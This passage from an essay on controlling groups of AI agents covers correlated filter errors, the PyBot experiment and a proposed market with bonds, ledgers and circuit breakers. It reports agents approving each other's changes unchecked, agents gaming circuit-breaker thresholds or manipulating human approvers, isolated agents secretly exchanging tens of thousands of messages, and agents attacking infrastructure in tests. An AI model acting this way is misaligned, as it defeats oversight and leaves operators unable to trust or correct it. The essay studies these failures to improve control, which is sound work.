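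The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't go straight into the table, which lists the chance that a second model is wrong when the first is. If filters can only answer "allow" or "block", two wrong answers to the same payment always match. An operator has to measure how often its filters are wrong together on its own payments.

Replacing one of the models with a person doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the classifier missed about 116. The human testers rejected only six of those, but would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed apparently looked harmless to people too.

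### PyBot's approvals

Agents that check one another's work can also make the checking meaningless. In Hugging Face's PyBot experiment of November 2026, agents exchanged about 175,000 messages and merged more than 8,500 changes into their shared work over nine days, or roughly one change every minute and a half. If a person needed ten minutes to review each change, keeping up would have taken about 20 people working eight hours every day.

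The agents approved each other's changes without independently checking them. The record of such a project can show that a second agent approved every change, even though nobody examined them. Suppose 170 of 8,500 changes (2%) were faulty. A reviewer who caught 80% of the faults would leave 34, while an agent that approves whatever its partner submits would leave all 170. Separating the roles of author and reviewer helps only if the reviewer's decision depends on the work. An operator can test this by planting known faults among the changes, as some researchers recommend for human reviewers.

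PyBot's other finding favours division, because limits enforced from outside the agents held better than instructions to them. Over thousands of messages, an agent told not to delete files may come across a plausible reason to make an exception. If its account has no permission to delete files, the restriction works as well on the ninth day as on the first. Neither finding compares the group with one agent doing the same work, so PyBot is evidence more about how to control a group of agents than about whether to create one.

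### Governing agents through a market

Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of outside limits on a much larger scale. They argue that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that delegate work to one another. People might not notice when the group became generally capable, because testing any one agent wouldn't show it. The researchers therefore want to govern how the agents interact by designing the market in which the agents trade services.

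If the assistant hired its booking agent in such a market, the process might go like this:

1. The travel company registers the agent under a cryptographic identity tied to the company's own legal identity. The agent must pass safety tests and have a reliable way for authorised people to stop it.
2. The agent's registered role determines which tools it can call and which data it can read.
3. Before an important task, the agent's owner deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently.
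4. The market records each transaction in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.
5. An AI judge compares the booking with the agreed terms, and a program releases the payment only if the judge approves.
6. If transactions suddenly speed up, or one group of agents takes an unusual share of the computing power, automatic "circuit breakers" raise fees, slow the agents or stop them.

This market design is the first of four layers. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and software, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a collection of agents might be "a more governable substrate" than a single general system, because regulators could act on visible transactions instead of a model's hidden workings.

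The market can also charge agents for harm they cause to others. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text, which makes it harder for everyone to search. The fee for a new entry could rise with its similarity to existing ones, so an entry that was 95% redundant would cost a lot. In the assistant's shared folder, this would discourage copies of the model from repeating the false note about an airline. It would also discourage a copy from adding the same finding after checking the airline's timetable itself. Tomašev and colleagues concede that some redundancy is useful.

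The design relies on good detection, because the bond needed to deter cheating grows as detection gets worse. Suppose the booking agent's owner gains \$30 whenever the agent hides a cheaper fare. If the overseer catches one case in ten, the bond has to exceed \$300 to make cheating unprofitable. If the overseer runs a similar model with the same blind spots and catches only one in a hundred, it has to exceed \$3,000, which a small travel company may not be able to lock up for every booking.

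Tomašev and colleagues raise several serious objections themselves. The market is useful only if agents can affect the real world, but every way they can do so could also let harm spread beyond the market. The people who approve important actions may get more requests than they can handle, or agents may manipulate them. Agents may also learn to stay just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker, so the trigger levels would have to change and remain secret. Whoever runs the identity register and the ledger would have enormous power, and if a company or the agents themselves captured those systems, they could use the safeguards to do harm.

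Safety checks also raise an agent's price, and clients may not be able to tell which agents make them. Suppose a careful booking agent charges \$5.00, and a careless one charges \$4.50 because it skips the checks. If careful agents make a \$150 error on 0.5% of bookings and careless ones on 2%, the checks save the client \$2.25 per booking and add only \$0.50 to the price. But a client who can't tell the agents apart will choose the cheaper one. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of agents, finds that its own rules against monopolies don't address this problem. Its plan includes a certification scheme that avoids penalising agents that comply, and ways to detect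 general capability that emerges from a group.

A more basic difficulty is getting agents into the market at all. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, distinguishes economies that people design from those that arise spontaneously, and closed economies from those that trade freely with the outside. A spontaneous, fully open agent economy would be agents taking part in the human economy, as the assistant's booking agent already does. Its owner would have to accept new limits to join a designed market, so somebody would need to make membership compulsory or very profitable.

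The claim about visible transactions is also weaker than it first appears. Each agent in the market still contains a large model with hidden workings, which is why the second layer requires every agent to be safe individually. The proposal adds a way to contain failures but doesn't remove the original problem. It also depends on its four layers failing largely independently, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each layer misses a tenth of the dangers, the four combined miss one in 10,000 when their failures are independent, but one in ten when they all miss the same dangers. Many of the measures don't yet exist in working form, so nobody has tested the combination.

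### When division helps

Each benefit of division depends on a condition that an operator can check. For example, reading the messages between parts is enough to follow the work only if the operator knows every channel the parts use. That condition is easy to meet when a router hands each request to one agent, as in most of the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted. It was not met at OpenAI, where, according to METR (2026), supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An operator should doubt its list of channels when capable agents share storage and have a reason to cooperate.

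Operators can safely replace one part of a system only if its interface is narrow, meaning that the rest of the system relies on little beyond what the interface guarantees. They commonly achieve this for the format of messages but seldom for their content. Many prompts lost accuracy when a supplier updated its model, which suggests that systems usually rely on much that the interface doesn't guarantee. A narrow interface is easiest to achieve for parts that return a number or a yes or no, and hardest for parts that return advice.

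For redundancy to work, the errors have to be largely independent. Given the 2025 measurements, this is the condition least likely to hold by default, at least among strong language models. An operator can make independent errors more likely by mixing methods. A fixed spending limit and a language model are unlikely to fail for the same reason, whereas two language models often will. Checking a payment against the bank's record also adds information that a second reading of the same message could not.

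Permissions help only if the parts can't change them. Operators have more control over this condition than over the others, and the evidence for it is fairly consistent. PyBot's outside limits held better than its instructions, and OpenAI found its agents far less likely to attack infrastructure under its normal ChatGPT protections than under the test's. But a limit also has to be connected to something that enforces it. Knight Capital had set a suitable limit, but its router was still able to trade beyond it.

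Finally, somebody needs authority over the whole collection of agents, or the operator may find a fault and have no power to correct it. Only an organisation that governs every agent has this authority, although shared rules can replace some of it. Authority alone isn't enough, since OpenAI had it in July 2026 and still didn't know what its agents were doing.

Nobody has counted how many real systems meet all five conditions. With some effort, the assistant's operator could meet most of them for its own pools, index and tool servers, although its filters and model copies may still make the same mistakes. The operator can also limit the messages it accepts from the booking agent and cap what it pays, but the other channels, permissions and models belong to the travel company.
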